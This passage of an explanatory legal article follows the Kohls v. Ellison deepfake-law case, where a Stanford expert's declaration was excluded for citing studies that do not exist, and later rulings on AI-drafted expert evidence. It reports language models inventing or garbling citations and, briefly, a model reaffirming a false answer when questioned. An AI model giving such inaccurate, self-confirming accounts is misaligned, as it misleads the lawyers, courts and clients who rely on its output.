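She also never ruled on whether trusting an expert's citations counts as excusable neglect. Because she had decided not to consider any testimony from Hancock on the injunction, Ellison's excuse for filing late no longer mattered, and she denied his motion as moot. She therefore applied none of the four factors, and she did not say whether the editorial supports paragraph 19.

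Provinzino sanctioned no one. She did not fault Hancock for using AI in his research, and wrote that AI could change legal practice for the better. She criticized lawyers and experts who give up their own judgment for "ready-made, AI-generated answers". She did not directly address whether an expert may use a language model to draft sworn testimony, but her advice to "verify AI-generated content in legal submissions" implies that an expert may if someone checks the result.

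### The advice to lawyers

Provinzino also discussed the duties of Ellison's lawyers in the order. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into what they file. She took Ellison at his word that his office had not known about the fake citations, and she noted that his counsel had sincerely apologized at the hearing. But she reminded the lawyers that the Supreme Court had in 1989 called their responsibility under the rule "personal, nondelegable", so they could not leave it to Hancock.

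Provinzino then wrote that a reasonable inquiry "may now require" lawyers to ask whether a witness used AI to draft a declaration and how the witness checked the results. This was a suggestion, not a holding, which is a ruling on a point the judge must settle to decide the case. She introduced it with "the Court suggests", did not need it to exclude the declaration, and did not find that Ellison's lawyers had broken the rule. Volokh kept her "may" in the headline of a separate Volokh Conspiracy post on the passage, *Attorneys May Have to Ask Expert Witnesses "Whether They Have Used AI"*.

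Both questions would have been useful in November. If Ellison's lawyers had asked only whether Hancock used AI, he could have said yes and assured them that he had edited the text. If they had also asked how he had verified it, he might have gone back and checked the reference list.

Provinzino suggested only that lawyers talk to their witnesses, and said nothing about telling the court or the other side. In *Matter of Weber*, a ruling the plaintiffs had cited, a New York court for wills and estates had gone further, saying in October 2024 that lawyers must tell the court when AI has helped produce evidence they want to submit. The Minnesota Reformer reported that the expert in that case had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his math. *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence*, an article on the *LSU Law Review*'s website, argues that lawyers probably must also tell their clients when an expert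 relies heavily on generative AI.

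## What followed from the order, in the case and beyond it?

Provinzino denied the preliminary injunction on the same day she excluded the Hancock declaration, which the state had submitted to help oppose it. The exclusion almost certainly did not affect that result. She did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, and in a footnote to the injunction ruling she called the state's expert opinions "largely irrelevant" to the result.

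### Why the injunction failed

A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Provinzino ruled that Kohls lacked standing. The law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, so in her view it excludes true parody. Kohls had labeled his videos as parody, so on that reading he faced no injury from the law.

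Franson did have standing, because she had retweeted Musk's post of the Harris video without a parody label. Ellison's office argued that the script was too implausible for anyone to believe, even without a label. Provinzino responded by quoting West, the state's other expert, who had written that deepfakes are "plausibly realistic, so much so that users often cannot tell" what is real. West's declaration, which had not been excluded, therefore helped the plaintiffs on this point.

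But Franson had waited too long. She asked for an injunction more than 16 months after the governor signed the original law in May 2023, and Provinzino reasoned that someone facing urgent harm would have gone to court sooner. Franson said she had not understood the law's reach until another legislator posted a reminder about it in July 2024. Provinzino found this hard to accept from someone who had voted for the bill, and considered the harm partly self-inflicted. Kohls, by contrast, had asked for an injunction against California's law the day that state's governor signed it.

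### The appeal did not concern Hancock

The plaintiffs appealed in February 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Opening Brief of Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson* (2025) raised three issues: Kohls's standing, Franson's delay and the law's constitutionality. The plaintiffs had no reason to contest the exclusion because they had asked for it. They told the appeals court that Ellison had "relied heavily" on Hancock, but conceded in a footnote that the expert reports "would not have been greatly relevant" to the ruling.

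On February 9, 2026, a three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit affirmed the denial of the injunction in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026). Kohls had argued that the law also hurt him by discouraging other people from sharing his videos. Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote for the court that users had retweeted the Harris video over 240,000 times, and that Kohls had offered no evidence of lost shares or income. Franson had argued that the 2024 amendments made the law a greater threat to her because she could now lose her seat if convicted. Colloton wrote that the amendments changed only the law's timing and penalties, and that the basic ban had applied to her since 2023.

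The plaintiffs' lawyer said at oral argument that they wanted "guidance" on the constitutional claims. Colloton wrote that the court "does not sit to dispense guidance" on matters it need not decide. He left Kohls free to offer more evidence of standing and Franson free to seek a permanent injunction.

Colloton did not mention Hancock or the exclusion order. Legal AI Governance (2026), an online tracker of AI hallucination cases, mistakenly lists the exclusion order as "Affirmed by the Eighth Circuit on February 9, 2026". Provinzino issued two orders on January 10, 2025, and the appeals court reviewed only the one on the injunction. The error matters to anyone citing the exclusion, because other judges may find Provinzino's order persuasive but don't have to follow it, whereas a published appeals court decision binds the federal trial courts in its region.

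In March 2026 the plaintiffs asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. They relied partly on its December ruling that Missouri teachers had standing to challenge mandatory antiracism training, according to a press report excerpted in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Just the News* (2026). The court refused. The institute's case page lists the lawsuit as on hold for possible coordination with a similar challenge by X Corp., which runs Musk's social network.

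### X's lawsuit and the law today

X sued Ellison in 2025, arguing that the Minnesota law is unconstitutional and conflicts with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The court paused the constitutional claims in July because of the *Kohls* appeal but let the Section 230 claim proceed, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

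Provinzino ruled against X on December 2, 2025, throwing out its Section 230 claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Weld (2025), in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, attributed the result to standing, so the ruling does not appear to reject X's reading of the federal law. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes her reasoning in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*: X had not shown that it "has ever received a report of a deepfake" through its own technology or its partners. X has since amended its complaint, and Ellison has asked the judge to dismiss the new version, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

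Minnesota can keep enforcing its law during the lawsuit, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) noted. The law is unusually strict. *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026), republished by the Kansas Press Association, cites a June 2026 count of 31 states with election deepfake laws. Of these, 28 require disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit some deepfakes even if they carry an AI warning. This may overstate how strict Minnesota is after the *Kohls* rulings, since both courts held that the law did not cover Kohls's videos because of their labels. Neither court decided whether an AI warning alone would exempt a video that isn't a parody.

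If either lawsuit reaches the constitutional question, expert evidence could matter a great deal. In *281 Care Committee*, the appeals court faulted Minnesota for defending its earlier law with common sense instead of empirical evidence. The plaintiffs have quoted one of the deepfake bill's sponsors, who called it "prophylactic" and acknowledged that no politically consequential deepfake had yet appeared in Minnesota.

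### What critics made of the episode

Most of the coverage began with the irony that a scholar of deception had sworn to AI-made falsehoods while defending a law against deepfakes. Law360's case page, *Kohls et al v. Ellison et al*, lists the headlines "Stanford AI Prof Accused Of Filing AI-Generated Expert Brief" and "Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief". Provinzino also held his expertise against him. As quoted in Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief*, she wrote that she would expect more diligence from lawyers, "let alone an expert in AI misinformation" at a famous university. His expertise makes the carelessness harder to excuse, but it doesn't affect whether his claims about deepfakes were right.

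Calling the declaration "AI-generated" was also an exaggeration. The record confirms that GPT-4o drafted only two of its paragraphs, from points that Hancock had supplied. The plaintiffs' lawyers exaggerated similarly on their case page, calling the declaration "apparently the product of an AI algorithm", but by April 2025 they were telling the appeals court, more accurately, that Hancock had "partially drafted" it with ChatGPT. Provinzino objected to the sworn citations to studies that do not exist, though the lawyers' page suggests that she distrusted the declaration because AI had generated it.

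Mike Masnick of Techdirt was a more sympathetic critic. He opposed the Minnesota law but knew and liked Hancock, and credited him with years of research that had helped debunk moral panics. He believed Hancock's explanation but still called the conduct "completely unacceptable" for a sworn declaration. He thought the main error was asking a language model to draft a paragraph at all. Masnick uses models to review and challenge his own articles, but not to write them.

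This ban on AI drafting is stricter than Provinzino's rule, since she asked only that people verify what the model produces. It would have prevented both invented studies, but not necessarily the wrong author names in the third reference, so someone would still have to check the references.

In The College Fix's *Experts weigh in on ‘misinformation’ scholar who used fake AI citations*, Andrew Torrance, a law professor at the University of Kansas, said, "You really should check every sentence that an AI generates." He warned that a model sometimes reaffirms its answer when a user questions it, so asking ChatGPT whether a study exists is a poor test. Torrance also wants authors to disclose their use of AI. Disclosure could have prompted Ellison's lawyers to check Hancock's references, though it would not have corrected them. Chance Layton of the National Association of Scholars would limit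 AI's role in academic papers to a "whiteboard" for ideas, and said the episode adds to a lack of confidence in experts. Hancock did not reply to the site's emails.

### Did the correction prove that counterspeech works?

At the hearing in December 2024, the plaintiffs also argued that counterspeech is the best remedy for deepfakes, and gave their own exposure of Hancock's fabricated citations as an example.

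The exposure worked, and Hancock admitted the errors within a month of the filing. This somewhat supports the plaintiffs' point about timing, since the lawyers took only two weeks to report the first fake study and Minnesota's ban covers periods of 90 days.

It provides much less evidence about reach, which was central to Ellison's argument. In court, the person to persuade was a judge whose job was to read both sides, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had a strong incentive to check the references, which are easy to check. Voters scrolling past a video are in a very different position.

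The plaintiffs also went beyond counterspeech by asking Provinzino to exclude the declaration, which she did. Courts have long excluded unreliable evidence, and few people would say that this justifies censoring political speech. But the false citations lost their influence partly because a judge used her authority to exclude them, which is closer to what Minnesota wants to do with deepfakes than to the counterspeech the plaintiffs recommend.

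The Harris video would be a better test of counterspeech. On appeal, the plaintiffs cited fact-checkers' alerts about the video as an example of counterspeech, but they gave no figures on how many viewers saw an alert or changed their minds. They had stronger legal support from a federal judge who blocked one of California's deepfake laws in October 2024, a month before Hancock's declaration, and found that counterspeech was the proper remedy.

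### Later rulings on experts and AI

Four months after Provinzino's order, lawyers in California cited it against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. Music publishers had sued Anthropic for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 the two sides were arguing over how large a sample of Claude's prompts and outputs the company had to hand over. Olivia Chen, an Anthropic data scientist, supported the company's position in a declaration. One of her footnotes cited an article under a nonexistent title and listed authors who had never worked together.

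Anthropic (2025) filed a sworn statement in which one of its lawyers called a faulty footnote "an honest citation mistake". The footnote linked to a real article and gave the right journal, volume, pages and year, but the wrong title and authors. Claude had introduced those errors when the lawyers used it to format the citations, and their manual check had missed them. In Concord Music's *Publishers’ Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the publishers asked how Claude could have ignored the details of the linked article if the lawyers had really supplied them. They cited *Kohls* in support of striking the whole declaration.

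Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck only the paragraph that relied on the footnote. She called the error "a plain and simple AI hallucination", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI*, a law firm's review of such cases. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Partly Strikes Anthropic Expert’s Report, Citing AI Error* (2025) reported that she also found it unclear how a manual check could have missed the mistake, and said it undermined the credibility of the whole declaration. The publishers had asked for a sample of 25 million records and Anthropic had offered 1 million. Van Keulen ordered 5 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic's Olivia Chen's declaration* (2025).

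The lighter penalty is easy to defend. Chen based her claim on a real article, the link led to it, and the lawyers introduced the error. Hancock also said he had real articles in mind, but he had not cited them for those claims, and the fake citations came from his own drafting.

In *LeDouxx v. Outliers*, a federal court in Tacoma, Washington, went at least as far as Provinzino had. The plaintiff said she had tested positive on a military drug test because supplements she took contained amphetamines. According to Yeary (2026), writing on a drug and device law blog, she said the result had led to a court-martial prosecution and ended her military career. The defendants then identified apparently invented citations in several of her lawyer's filings and in the expert evidence. One of those filings, according to the U.S. District Court's *Order to Show Cause* (2026), was a *Daubert* motion,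 which challenged the reliability of the other side's experts.

The lawyer eventually admitted that she had helped prepare the expert reports and that the false citations came from two AI tools, but claimed she had not understood how to use them. The court sanctioned her in July 2026, and on August 18 it excluded an expert whose report contained several invented citations. It then dismissed the case for lack of evidence, with prejudice, which means the plaintiff cannot bring the same claims again. *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations*, on the Washington State Bar Association's blog NWSidebar, describes these events.

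The Tacoma court wrote that the citations "shatter … his credibility with this Court". Provinzino had used the same words about Hancock, and the court was probably quoting her, though NWSidebar omits the citation that followed them. The Tacoma ruling had a firmer legal basis than hers, because it found the expert's opinions inherently unreliable under Rule 702 itself, while Provinzino had applied a relaxed standard because her case was at an early stage. The consequences were also far worse for the Tacoma plaintiff, who lost her case, than for Minnesota, which turned out not to need Hancock's testimony.

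Other judges have accepted experts who used AI. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a federal court in New York refused to exclude an expert who had consulted a language model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it crucial that he had written his report from decades of experience and used the model only afterwards, to confirm his conclusions.

### What lawyers now ask their experts

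In December 2024, before Provinzino ruled, Dechert warned lawyers to be wary of letting experts draft any part of their testimony with AI, and recommended that both the expert and the lawyers check the citations. After the order, Greenberg Traurig repeated Provinzino's suggestion that lawyers question their experts about AI. By August 2026, after the Tacoma ruling, NWSidebar was calling such conversations "prudent practice".

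Legal AI Governance calls for lawyers to make asking about AI use part of hiring an expert, along with a documented verification step. That is sensible, but the tracker states that lawyers "must affirmatively inquire" about AI use, which presents as a duty what Provinzino had only suggested.

An expert whose citations are accurate can still be excluded. Willkie warned in December 2025 that a court may exclude an expert who cannot explain the AI analysis they relied on. In *Matter of Weber*, the New York case that preceded Provinzino's order, the expert could not remember his prompts or say what sources the chatbot had used. Hancock also had to reconstruct his prompts from memory. A lawyer could avoid this problem by asking the expert at the outset to save every AI conversation used for the report.

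A committee of the federal judiciary has proposed Rule 707, which would hold machine-generated evidence to reliability standards like those for expert witnesses. It had not taken effect when Greenberg Traurig described it. The rule would probably have made little difference to Hancock, since Rule 702 already required expert testimony to be reliable.
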